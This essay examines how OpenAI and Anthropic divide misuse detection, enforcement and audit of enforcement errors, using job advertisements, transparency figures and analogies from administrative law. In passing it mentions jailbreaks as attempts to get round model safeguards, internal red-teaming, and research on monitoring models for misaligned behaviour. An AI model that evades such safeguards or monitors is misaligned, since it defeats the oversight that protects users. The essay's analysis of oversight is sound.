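# Separating misuse detection, enforcement and enforcement research inside AI developers

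## The three functions and the path of a misuse case

AI developers forbid some uses of their models. OpenAI bars threats, terrorism and weapons development, among other things, and Anthropic has its own usage policy. These rules have little effect unless someone looks for users who break them and decides what to do about those they find. Someone should also check later how often violations were missed, users were wrongly flagged, or the response was wrong. A developer can give these jobs to one team or divide them among several, and it is not obvious which works better.

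Detection is the search for possible misuse, and much of it is automatic. A classifier is a model that scores conversations or accounts for signs of a given kind of misuse, and it flags any that score above a set threshold. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (updated in May 2026) lists other automated tools, including blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files. Users also report one another, and human investigators find cases by following up leads.

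Enforcement means deciding what to do about a case and doing it. The developer may dismiss the case, warn the user, restrict or close the account, or refer the case to the police or another outside authority.

Enforcement research studies how often detection and enforcement are wrong, and why. For example, a researcher might work out what share of last month's bans affected innocent people. This differs from research that builds better safeguards, such as training a stronger classifier.

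A fourth group, the policy function, writes the rules that detection and enforcement apply. These rules also determine which decisions count as mistakes. For example, whether it is a mistake to ban a novelist for writing violent fiction depends on whether the rules permit such fiction.

Internet platforms divided up this work long before chatbots. *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), assigns the rules to content policy teams, daily moderation to operations, the measurement of violations to data science, and the pursuit of abusive networks to threat discovery. Operations teams also handle quality assurance, so the same department runs the moderators and checks their work. In smaller companies, one team may perform several functions. A function is therefore a type of work that may or may not have its own team.

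### One case from flag to audit

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot when the guards leave a particular office building. Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned a former manager who works there. A classifier for violent intent gives the conversation 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold is 0.80, so the system flags the conversation and puts it in a queue.

A reviewer opens it and reads the earlier messages. The user has spent three weeks drafting a thriller about a dismissed employee, which makes the question look innocent. But the building is real, and in one message the user writes "I" instead of the character's name. The reviewer can't decide and escalates the case. An investigator, who has more time and can see more of the account, looks for a target, a means and a date, but finds only a target.

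Somebody now has to decide whether to ban the user and, separately, whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account of a user who later carried out a mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, but did not alert the police at the time of the ban. The company in the invented case also bans the user without telling the police. The user appeals and attaches the manuscript, but a second reviewer upholds the ban because the manuscript does not explain the real address.

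Months later, a researcher reviews this case as part of a random sample of closed cases. The researcher reads the evidence without seeing the outcome, concludes that the rules allowed the conversation, and records the ban as an error. That verdict is open to doubt. No attack took place, but this is weak evidence that the user was harmless, since a dangerous user might have given up after the ban. The researcher can still judge whether the decision fitted the rules and the evidence at the time.

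OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) describes a real sequence of this kind. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff with limited access to user information then assess it in context, including the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can find a violation or a sign that the user may commit violence, escalate the case for more detailed review, dismiss it or give it a low priority. For an offence that merits a ban, the company aims to cut off access at once, ban the user's other accounts and stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

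Referral follows a separate path. A limited subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, goes to an in-depth investigation that rates the risk by structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The criteria are flexible enough that a case can qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. That flexibility would matter for the invented user, who has only a target.

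In this account, OpenAI does not identify who holds the decision right over a referral, meaning the authority to settle the case without another team's consent. OpenAI was clearer about bans in an earlier post, which Al-Sibai quoted in the magazine Futurism. The "small team" that reviewed conversations about harming others could also ban accounts. OpenAI writes that it improves its methods in response to observed usage and expert advice, but it does not describe the last step of the invented case, in which someone samples closed cases to check whether the outcome was right.

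Cases that begin with a user's report take a similar route. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, reviewers sometimes find a different violation from the one the user alleged, and they close a report without action if they find no violation.

The published counts of law enforcement referrals are hard to interpret. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for that figure. Without knowing how many cases investigators considered, a reader cannot tell whether the threshold for referral was strict or loose. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. Child abuse reports follow another route and are far more numerous. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to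 the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that runs a central reporting hub.

### False positives, missed cases and how to count them

Detection can fail in two ways. A false positive is a harmless case that the developer treats as misuse. A missed case is real misuse that nobody flagged or acted on. Precision and recall measure how common these errors are. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real misuse, and recall is the share of real misuse that the system flags. The table uses an invented example of 100,000 conversations, 100 of which are real misuse.

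| | Flagged | Real misuse among them | False positives | Missed cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 400 | 80 | 320 | 20 | 20% | 80% |
| Same classifier, high threshold | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 40% | 60% |
| Better classifier | 208 | 80 | 128 | 20 | 38% | 80% |

With the low threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only about 0.3% of harmless conversations, but four in five flags are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one. Raising the threshold doubles precision but makes the classifier miss 20 more real cases. Somebody has to choose between these two rows, and a reviewer with a full queue would probably choose differently from a person who must answer for a missed attack.

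The third row avoids the trade-off, and its proportions come from a real system. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for images of child sexual abuse. OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Finding the same number with 52% of the flags makes each flag about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which agrees with OpenAI's own "about twice". Outside partners reported figures that measure different things. At the company fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which measures precision. SafetyKit found that the tool caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures recall for that kind of material. At invideo AI, one flagged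 case in four led to a ban, which measures neither precision nor recall because it also depends on how strict the company's enforcement is.

OpenAI (2026) took the unusual step of publishing its evaluation in a model card, a document on how a model was built and how well it performs. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms have relied on very few, opaque classifiers to find new abuse images, and that their makers have been reluctant to be the first to publish evidence of how well the classifiers work.

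Precision is easier to measure than recall, because reviewers get it as a by-product of checking the flagged conversations. Measuring recall requires searching the conversations that nobody flagged. In the first row of the table, 20 missed cases are spread among 99,600 unflagged conversations, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain 0.2 of them on average, and a researcher could read for weeks without finding one.

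*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a way round this that Anthropic tried. Clio is a system that uses a language model to summarise conversations and sort them into groups by topic. The team took a random sample of Claude conversations, had a model score each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and compared each group's average score with the rate at which the company's safety classifiers flagged it. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the disagreements were more useful. The classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

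Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's score as the truth, so their comparison would miss any error that the scoring model and the classifiers share. Any attempt to check detection with similar tools could have the same weakness. They also warn that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is no use for a single example of extreme misuse, which is what a planned attack usually looks like.

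Enforcement makes the same two kinds of error, but appeals reveal only wrongful bans, because nobody appeals when a user who should have been banned was not. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals, so about one appeal in nine succeeded. Across internet platforms in the EU, the European Commission counts 165 million appealed moderation decisions, of which platforms reversed 30%. Neither figure is an error rate, because few banned users appeal and Anthropic's total includes bans for reasons such as opening an account from an unsupported country.

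### Five ways to be separate

Engineers who check safety-critical software have argued for decades about what makes a checker independent. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a 1993 study of Space Shuttle software by a committee of the US National Research Council, breaks independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. For misuse work it helps to add two more, because the raw material is private conversations and the product is a decision about a person. Two functions can then have:

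- different people, so that whoever checks a decision took no part in it
- different managers, with separate reporting lines (the chain above a team, up to the executive who controls its members' careers and usually its budget)
- different access to data, so that one team can open conversations or account details that the other cannot
- different budgets, so that neither can starve the other of money
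- different decision rights, so that one can ban or refer a user, or choose which cases to audit, without the other's consent.

A company can have some of these without the rest. The Shuttle study describes a safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center that had its own management, because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle program. But the program still provided part of the office's money for checking software.

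Clio is an example of separate data access. In research runs, analysts see only summaries of groups, and the system discards groups with too few accounts. Tamkin and colleagues explain that in safety runs, Anthropic switches off some of these protections and can link results to individual accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff may view them. This arrangement protects privacy but does not determine who manages or pays either group. It also limits enforcement research, since a researcher with only summaries cannot re-examine a particular ban.

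Appeals at Anthropic show how little separation a working system may have. The company's Safeguards Team designs the detection systems and uses them to enforce the rules, and Anthropic tells banned users that the same team can look into their appeals. A different member of the team may well read the appeal, but that person would work under the same managers and budget.

No team inside a developer is independent by the strictest standard, so separation between a developer's own teams is always a matter of degree. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's current software handbook, requires checkers who are technically, managerially and financially independent and who do not belong to a company associated with the developer.

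### What separation might gain and lose

Separating the functions is meant to improve accountability by ensuring that nobody judges their own work. An investigator who recommended a ban has a reason to conclude, when reviewing it, that the ban was right. Reviewers can also approve bad decisions without any self-interest. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* warns that checkers inside a development team face peer pressure and risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions".

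The same chapter reports a drawback of separation. Air Force representatives told the committee that the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. This was practitioners' experience, which no one measured, but the mechanism is easy to see. Delay also matters more in misuse cases than in software, because a threat of violence may have to be handled within hours, while a development team may have months before a launch. Every boundary between teams also adds a handoff, in which one team passes a case and its evidence to another, and some of the evidence can be lost. In the invented case, the most telling detail was one message in which the user wrote "I". If the reviewer's note leaves it out, the person who decides on a referral will see only a novelist with a question about guards.

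The five kinds of separation probably differ in how much they hinder work on live cases. A separate budget for enforcement research delays no live case, but restricting access to account data might keep an investigator from seeing the three weeks of earlier conversations that give the question its meaning. So a developer has to ask which kind of separation, between which functions, adds enough accountability to justify the cases it may lose. No study has compared AI developers that separate these functions with developers that combine them, so the evidence has to come from company disclosures, individual failures, and older fields that have faced the same choice.

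## How AI developers divide the work

Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed about who handles misuse is in job advertisements and a few pages about particular teams. Advertisements are a weak source on how a company works in practice, but they usually list the team, the tasks and the other teams the new employee will deal with. This comparison covers only these two developers. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI may publish similar descriptions and may divide the work quite differently.

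TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* distinguishes centralised from dispersed ways of organising trust and safety, the industry's term for protecting a service and its users from abuse. In a centralised company, one team under one head does all of this work, from writing the rules to enforcing them, while in a dispersed company the staff sit in different business units and report to the head of each unit. According to TSPA, most large technology companies have chosen a centralised team, though some use hybrids. A centralised team must then split into sub-teams by function (such as engineering, operations or policy), by service, or by type of abuse. If it splits by type of abuse, one sub-team might handle spam and another child safety, while a single policy team writes the rules for both.

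### Anthropic's single department

Anthropic keeps most of this work in one department, Safeguards, which its job board also labels "Trust & Safety". In 2024 Anthropic was hiring for a Policy Enforcement team that worked alongside a Product Policy team. Safeguards still has a separate policy design team, but Anthropic now recruits many of its enforcement staff by type of harm.

Anthropic advertised three enforcement analyst jobs within 40 minutes on 10 July 2026. The analyst in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) reviews flagged accounts, decides what to do about them, and reports detection errors to engineers and data scientists so that they can improve precision and recall. The analyst in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) covers influence operations, election interference and surveillance, and also designs automated enforcement systems. The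 analyst in *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026) runs the review of suspected child abuse material by managing the queue, training the outside partners who review the content, and checking the quality of their decisions.

Managers of these teams have the same mix of duties. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being* puts one person in charge both of enforcement on child safety, mental health, exploitation and age checks, and of quality assurance for the enforcement reviews.

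Two jobs combine even more of these functions. One is Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement*, which deals with people who use Anthropic's models to train competing systems. The lead is responsible for everything "from detection signal development through enforcement action and post-enforcement measurement", so one person oversees all three functions for this kind of misuse. Anthropic is also the injured party in these cases. A manager might be slow to notice that the company had banned an innocent researcher if the ban seemed to protect its business, so the lack of an outside check is odd here.

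Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) describes the other job. This analyst decides what proof of identity to request from users, runs the case queue, checks contractors' work, and sets up the appeals process. If a contractor rejects a genuine document and the user loses access, the analyst who decided which documents would count also checks the contractor's decision and has designed the appeal. Nobody involved has much reason to notice if the original rule was too strict.

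Threat Intelligence is a separate team that works with the rest of Safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists six steps in its work:

1. Detect suspicious activity through automated tools, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners and public sources.
2. Investigate what the user was doing and how.
3. Attribute the activity to a person or group, where the evidence allows.
4. Disrupt it by banning the accounts.
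5. Strengthen the classifiers, policies and product safeguards with what the investigation found.
6. Share the findings with governments, partners or the public when relevant.

The first four steps keep detection and enforcement together, so an investigator who has spent weeks on a case does not have to explain it to someone new before anyone bans the accounts. But the first step can involve a handoff, because some cases come from the enforcement team, which can also ban users. In describing these steps, Anthropic does not explain which cases should move from one team to the other.

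The team also attacks Anthropic's own defences to find new ways round them, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*, a biography of the team's head. This practice, called red-teaming, can expose misuse that detection would miss, but it does not show which users the company has banned by mistake.

Engineers in the same department build most of the systems. The job in Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* is to develop monitoring systems that may take enforcement action automatically or put a case on a dashboard for an analyst. The same engineers analyse user reports and pass patterns of abuse to research teams, who use them to make later models harder to misuse. When a system can ban accounts automatically, the engineer who sets its threshold in effect makes the enforcement decision in advance.

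### OpenAI's several departments

OpenAI divides the work among more teams. Its Intelligence and Investigations team detects, investigates and disrupts misuse, especially when it is serious or new, according to OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator*. The team's findings help other teams write policies and build safeguards that work at scale. Integrity builds the large automated systems that identify and respond to harm. Product Policy writes the rules. User Safety and Risk Operations handles urgent cases and user reports, and manages the outside firms that supply some of the human reviewers. Another department, Safety Systems, builds safeguards and evaluations for the models themselves.

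Individual jobs overlap despite the apparent division by function, most clearly in child safety. OpenAI's *Child Safety Enforcement Specialist*, listed under Intelligence and Investigations, describes one team responsible for "detection, review, and enforcement" of the child safety rules. A specialist handles a case from the first look to the final outcome and can "make or recommend enforcement decisions" within set limits. Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children go through approved legal and operational reviews, so other people have a say before information about a user leaves the company.

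Another combined role, OpenAI's *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity*, involves building production systems for detection, review and enforcement, and investigating urgent cases, especially those that existing systems missed. An engineer who has just investigated a missed case knows which signal the system lacked and can add it without asking another team.

A newer London version of OpenAI's *Protection Scientist Engineer, Integrity* role has a narrower core technical task, which is detecting scams, suicide and self-harm, or jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards). But its other duties are broader, because the engineer must also connect detection to policy, review, enforcement and measurement, and evaluate both missed harms and false positives. The person who builds a detector therefore helps judge how well it works, although data scientists assist with the more difficult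 measurements.

Product Policy helps enforce rules as well as write them. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Product Policy, Cyber Policy Manager*, the team "develops, implements, enforces, and communicates" the company's policies, and the manager writes enforcement standards and sets out how staff should escalate cases. An older advertisement, *Product Policy Manager*, was for work on the company's system of penalties. These managers may never ban anyone themselves, but their standards determine much of what a reviewer can decide.

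Some cases reach a team that covers every kind of harm. OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst* describes Global Safety Response, which works around the clock on the most urgent cases. Its analysts resolve cases, act as incident managers when the policy or the law is unclear, and review the quality of decisions by teams around the world. They might review colleagues' cases but not their own, so different people would resolve and review each case but report to the same managers.

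OpenAI is harder than Anthropic to fit into TSPA's scheme. The closest description is a hybrid, with departments that differ mainly by function and jobs inside them that often differ by harm. OpenAI is not dispersed in TSPA's sense, because it has specialist safety and policy teams rather than safety staff scattered among business units. The advertisements also don't show one head above all of these teams.

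TSPA argues that a centralised team is more accountable, because one person answers for everything from advice on products to enforcement. By "accountable", TSPA means that the company knows whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong. The case for separating the functions is instead about whether anyone else checks the work. A developer could have both kinds of accountability, with one head of trust and safety and an auditor outside that person's control. It could also have neither, if several teams shared a case and no one audited any of them. TSPA's claim is a professional body's judgement, not a measured result, but it does show that adding teams can make responsibility less clear.

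### How far to trust a job advertisement

Some of these advertisements contain plain mistakes. Anthropic's *Enforcement Operations Lead* opens by describing an analyst who will test models before and after launch, but the duties it lists are managing outside content reviewers, preparing figures for regulators and handling copyright cases. The opening matches Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Safety Evaluations* word for word, so someone probably copied it and forgot to change it. A reader who relied on the opening would conclude, probably wrongly, that one person at Anthropic both tests models and runs enforcement operations.

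OpenAI's advertisements are also inconsistent about where teams belong. The company lists the Singapore job in Global Safety Response under Trust & Safety. It lists a Dublin job, *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response*, under User Operations, and that advertisement places the team within the Support organisation. The difference could reflect a reorganisation, a local arrangement or outdated text. It matters because TSPA expects the reporting line to affect how much influence a safety team has. For example, a team under the chief operating officer may lose out when safety conflicts with revenue, whereas a team under the chief legal officer may concentrate on compliance. The advertisements do not show which executives control OpenAI's operations staff or its investigators.

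Both companies are also changing quickly. OpenAI's *Operations Enablement Program Manager, User Safety & Risk Operations* is the first job of its kind in that team, and OpenAI wants applicants with experience in places where "ownership models" are "still being defined". OpenAI's *Data Science Manager, Integrity* will help define the boundaries of responsibility as the organisation grows. Several of the advertisements are available only as copies on other job sites, which can stay up long after the company has filled or dropped the post.

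Even an accurate job advertisement doesn't show whether the company hired anyone or what happens when two teams disagree. Advertisements also often say that a candidate will "own" a process from end to end, which may mean only coordinating it. To know who has the authority to approve a ban or a referral, one would need the written rule and preferably records of cases in which another team objected. Advertisements are better evidence that a company has combined two tasks in one job than that it has separated them, because a person described as an investigator may still make decisions that the advertisement doesn't mention.

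### Scoring the five kinds of separation

The table applies the five kinds of separation to three pairs of functions at each developer. "No" means that, according to the published descriptions, the same people perform both functions or both functions are under the same department. "Partly" means that the descriptions show some separation, with clear exceptions. "Unknown" means that the descriptions contain too little information to tell.

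| Developer and functions | People | Managers | Data access | Budgets | Decision rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: detection and enforcement | Partly | No | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic: enforcement and enforcement research | Partly | No | Partly | Unknown | No |
| Anthropic: policy and enforcement | Partly | No | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |
| OpenAI: detection and enforcement | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | No |
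| OpenAI: enforcement and enforcement research | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: policy and enforcement | Partly | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | Partly |

No cell contains a plain "yes". The scores are judgements, and another reader might score some cells one step higher or lower. For example, the "no" for decision rights between detection and enforcement at Anthropic is based on Threat Intelligence, which both finds misuse and bans the accounts. Detection and enforcement are more separate for an analyst working through a queue of cyber cases, because engineers built the classifier that filled the queue.

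The companies differ most in the column for managers. Anthropic's policy design team and enforcement leads appear to report to managers within Safeguards, so the head of that department could probably settle a dispute between them. At OpenAI, a similar dispute between Product Policy and Intelligence and Investigations might have to go to a more senior executive. That separation gives each team more protection from the other, but disputes may take longer to settle, and the executive who settles them will know less about the case.

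There is no information on budgets at either company, and almost none on data access. The one "partly" for data access reflects Clio's research runs, in which analysts see only summaries. OpenAI may be moving in a similar direction, since its *Researcher, Safety & Privacy* role involves developing ways to detect harm without exposing sensitive user data. If that succeeds, the people who build detection could work with less private information than the people who decide cases.

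### Type of harm or function

The job titles suggest that both companies divide the work mainly by type of harm. Following a cyber case and a child safety case through each company would test this. If the work were divided mainly by harm, each case would stay with its own team from the first flag to the final decision. If it were divided mainly by function, both cases would pass through the same series of teams.

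OpenAI's child safety team and Anthropic's lead for frontier abuse fit the first pattern, but most of the other jobs do not. Anthropic's analysts specialise in a harm, but they depend on engineers, data scientists and a policy design team whose work appears to cover many harms. OpenAI divides jobs first by function and then by harm, with a policy manager for cyber, engineers for scams or self-harm, and an *Abuse Investigator (AI Self-Improvement Risk)*. Global Safety Response does not divide its work by type of harm.

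So many of the people who handle cases are divided mainly by type of harm, while those who write the rules or build the tools are still divided mainly by function. Dividing cases by harm lets analysts apply specialist knowledge. For example, a request for code that exploits a software flaw may come from a criminal or from someone defending a network. An analyst with a background in security, which Anthropic requires for its cyber job, is more likely to tell them apart.

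Dividing the work by type of harm causes problems when one user fits two categories. If someone uses a chatbot to blackmail teenagers with intimate images, a fraud team might see a small extortion scheme, while the child safety team might see a few ambiguous messages about a person of unknown age. Each could reasonably give its half of the case a low priority. TSPA warns of a similar problem when a company has separate reviewers for each product, because reviewers who do not communicate may make contradictory decisions.

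Dividing the work by type of harm does not create independent review. The cyber team, for example, does not review the child safety team's bans. Ten teams could each detect misuse, decide how to respond and evaluate their own work, leaving the company with no more independent review than if it had a single team.

### Who grades enforcement

A research team might provide that review. In 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team of ten people, led by Mrinank Sharma, shortly after it released Constitutional Classifiers, a method of blocking jailbreaks. The team planned to work on jailbreak resistance, automated red-teaming, and ways to monitor for misuse by users and misaligned behaviour by models. It expected to work closely with the wider Safeguards organisation and to learn quickly whether its safety measures worked in practice.

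That is research on building better safeguards. The announcement includes nothing about sampling closed cases or measuring how many bans were wrong. The team might learn that a new classifier stops more attacks without learning whether a reviewer misjudged the users it flagged. Its work may also have changed since then, because Sharma announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, as NDTV reported.

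OpenAI's Safety Systems has a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* job is about making models behave safely and robustly. The Preparedness team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* measures the capabilities of models. Neither job involves checking whether the company treated a particular user correctly.

Two of OpenAI's data scientist roles are the closest match to enforcement research. The *Data Scientist, Integrity Measurement* role involves estimating how common severe harms are, measuring "the quality of our response", and looking for gaps in review, detection and enforcement. The *Data Scientist, Safety* role adds evaluating classifiers and human review, and weighing false positives against missed cases. Someone in such a role could discover, for instance, that reviewers dismiss too many real threats.

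But these data scientists work inside the groups whose results they measure. The measurement job is in Integrity, which builds the systems that detect and respond to harm. The job's metrics may also serve as targets and go into reports for leaders and the public. A team with a target to meet has a reason to prefer the metric that makes it look best, even if nobody falsifies a number. On the other hand, a data scientist close to the work knows what the records mean and can get a fault corrected quickly. The team described in OpenAI's *Data Science Manager, Integrity* is even closer to the work, since it builds both measurement systems and detection strategies.

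Anthropic also has data scientists in Safeguards, whose work, according to the job advert *Data Scientist, Safeguards*, includes defining measures of success and studying user behaviour "to identify new enforcement opportunities". That search is useful for finding missed cases, but it would not find users who have lost their accounts unfairly, because it looks for users the company has not yet acted against.

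Quality assurance is more common than either kind of research, but it usually checks only whether reviewers applied the guidelines correctly. Suppose the guidelines treat any real address in violent fiction as a threat. A reviewer bans the novelist in the invented case, and a second person confirms that the ban followed the guidelines, so quality assurance records a correct decision. Enforcement research would also examine how many such bans affected harmless writers and whether the guideline was a good one. An enforcement lead who helped write the guideline is badly placed to do that research.

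OpenAI's *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* also writes retrospectives on the effects of the company's safety work. The writer belongs to the team whose impact the retrospectives describe, so the team is in a sense reviewing its own record. The advertisement asks for someone who is careful about uncertainty and will not overstate the findings, but the job is to turn the team's work into persuasive accounts for executives, governments and the public.

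None of these jobs consists mainly of reopening closed cases and reporting errors to someone outside the teams that made the decisions. Anthropic or OpenAI may employ someone to do this under a title that neither has advertised, perhaps in internal audit, which checks other units' work and reports to the board.

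## The argument for separation, from law and economics

The argument for dividing power began with governments. In *Federalist, no. 47*, a 1788 newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution, Madison sets out the reasons the French philosopher Montesquieu had given forty years earlier. A ruler who both makes and executes the laws may make tyrannical laws in order to execute them tyrannically. A judge who also makes the laws has arbitrary control over people's lives, and a judge who also executes them "might behave with all the violence of an oppressor".

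In an AI company, the policy function makes the rules, while enforcement both applies them and judges the user. Someone who did all three could ban the novelist in the invented case and then write a rule against real addresses in fiction to justify the ban. Detection resembles police work. Enforcement research does not decide anyone's case, so it has no equivalent among the three branches of government. It is closer to an audit, so Montesquieu's argument applies to it only indirectly.

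Critics of the proposed constitution complained that it mixed the branches. Madison replied that Montesquieu had objected only to the same people holding the whole power of two branches. He reviewed the state constitutions and found none that kept the branches completely apart. On that reading, a company can let its policy writers help with enforcement, as OpenAI does, without much danger. The role of the Anthropic analyst who handles identity checks, from the rules to the appeals process, is closer to what Montesquieu objected to.

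Madison also noticed that the state constitutions did little to keep the branches apart in practice, even where they formally required separation. His remedy, in *Federalist 51*, was to give the members of each branch the means and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For that to work, one branch should have little say over who joins another or what its members earn. Giving two jobs to different people would not have satisfied Madison if the same superior appointed and paid both.

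### Agencies that investigate and judge

US federal agencies seem to break Montesquieu's rule routinely. *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, a 1980 appeals court ruling, describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, handles a case. One of the FTC's attorneys presents the evidence against a company to an administrative law judge the FTC has designated. The FTC then decides whether the company broke the law.

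Congress dealt with this problem in 1946 by separating staff inside each agency. Section 554(d) of the law, which appears in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers formal hearings and restricts both investigators and judges:

- Someone who investigates or prosecutes a case may not help to decide it, or a factually related one, except by appearing publicly as a witness or counsel.
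- The employee who hears the evidence may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency.
- That employee may not consult anyone about a disputed fact unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part.

The law therefore requires different people and different managers, but not different budgets. The restriction on private consultation could matter a good deal in a misuse case. If an investigator tells the decision-maker over lunch that the novelist seemed dangerous, the remark may influence the outcome in a way nobody can check later. Agency heads are exempt from these restrictions, so the FTC's commissioners can approve a complaint and later decide the case.

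In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath*, a deportation case from 1950, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected an arrangement in which investigators judged one another's cases. The immigration inspector who presided had not investigated that case but investigated similar ones as part of the job. The Court held that Congress had meant the Administrative Procedure Act to curb this mixing of roles. Congress exempted deportation hearings from the Act later that year, presumably because the separation was expensive.

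The Constitution requires less separation than the Act does. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and then planned to hold a hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing because the board was not an independent judge of charges from its own investigation. The Supreme Court reversed that decision.

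The Court presumed that officials are honest. Anyone who challenged a combined agency had to show a serious risk of bias "under a realistic appraisal of psychological tendencies and human weakness". The Court compared the board with judges, who may issue a warrant for someone's arrest and later preside at the trial. Deciding that there is enough evidence for a charge differs from deciding that the charge is true, and a hearing may bring out evidence that changes the conclusion. The Court also thought that agencies were too varied for one form of organisation to suit them all.

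This reasoning is less reassuring for chatbot users than it was for doctors. The Court relied on a hearing at which Larkin and his lawyer could contest the evidence before the board decided. OpenAI aims to cut off a seriously abusive user at once, and the user can appeal only afterwards.

The board's own arrangements may be more useful to an AI developer than the ruling. According to the board, an employee had gathered the evidence and a state attorney had presented it. After the lower court's decision, the board began assigning one member to investigate each new case and keeping the other members out of the investigation. A small enforcement team could copy this last arrangement without hiring anyone or creating a department.

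The Court distinguished this case from one in which officials review their own earlier decisions. Its previous rulings on parole and probation had held that when the law requires a review, someone other than the original decision-maker must conduct it. A developer following the same approach could let one team investigate and ban users, but would have someone else hear the appeals and audit the bans.

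The Court also recognised that some decision-makers are too likely to be biased, including those with a financial interest in the outcome. Anthropic has a stake in banning people who train competing models, though its lead for frontier abuse may have no personal stake.

In two fields Congress went further and gave the judging to a separate agency. Under a 1970 law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration writes and enforces workplace safety rules, while an independent commission hears the cases. Congress did much the same for mines in 1977. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, examined how this worked in *The Split-Enforcement Model for Agency Adjudication* (1986). The study could not establish whether the split made decisions fairer than those of a single agency would have been.

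The study did find that the 1970 law left unclear which agency had final authority to interpret the rules. The agencies clashed unnecessarily, and courts were unsure which to follow. The later mine safety law largely avoided this problem. ACUS recommended that the judging agency normally accept the rule-writers' interpretation unless it was arbitrary or unlawful.

An AI developer could have the same problem. Suppose a researcher concludes that the rules allowed the novelist's conversation, and the policy team disagrees. Unless the company has decided in advance whose interpretation counts, the two teams could argue about the error rate for months without correcting any bans.

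### A wall around the enforcers

*Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) applies the agencies' approach to internet platforms. Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that most reformers picture moderation as a court system in which each user should have a right to individual review. Because platforms make so many decisions, individual review produces what Douek calls "accountability theatre". The most important choices come earlier, when a company designs its system and decides, for example, which kind of error to prefer.

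Appeals also give a distorted picture of a platform's mistakes. Douek told Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*, that the board that hears appeals against Facebook's decisions once reported 20 times as many appeals from users who wanted their own posts restored as from users who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, so the gap surely doesn't mean that Facebook was 20 times worse at deciding what to remove than at deciding what to leave up.

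Douek would rather prevent bias than correct it on appeal. According to *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (Pluralistic, 2022), Cory Doctorow's summary of a draft, Douek proposes a wall between the staff who enforce the rules and those "whose job performance is measured against other metrics", such as growth or lobbying. The enforcers would also have a separate reporting line. Douek had in mind reports that Facebook's lobbyists and growth teams had interfered with moderators' decisions.

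At an AI developer, such a wall might stop a sales manager from blocking a ban on a large customer. But it would not separate detection, enforcement and enforcement research from one another, because all three would be on the same side. Another of Douek's proposals is closer to enforcement research. A platform would review together all its decisions against users under one type of rule over a certain period, and look for faults that no single appeal would reveal.

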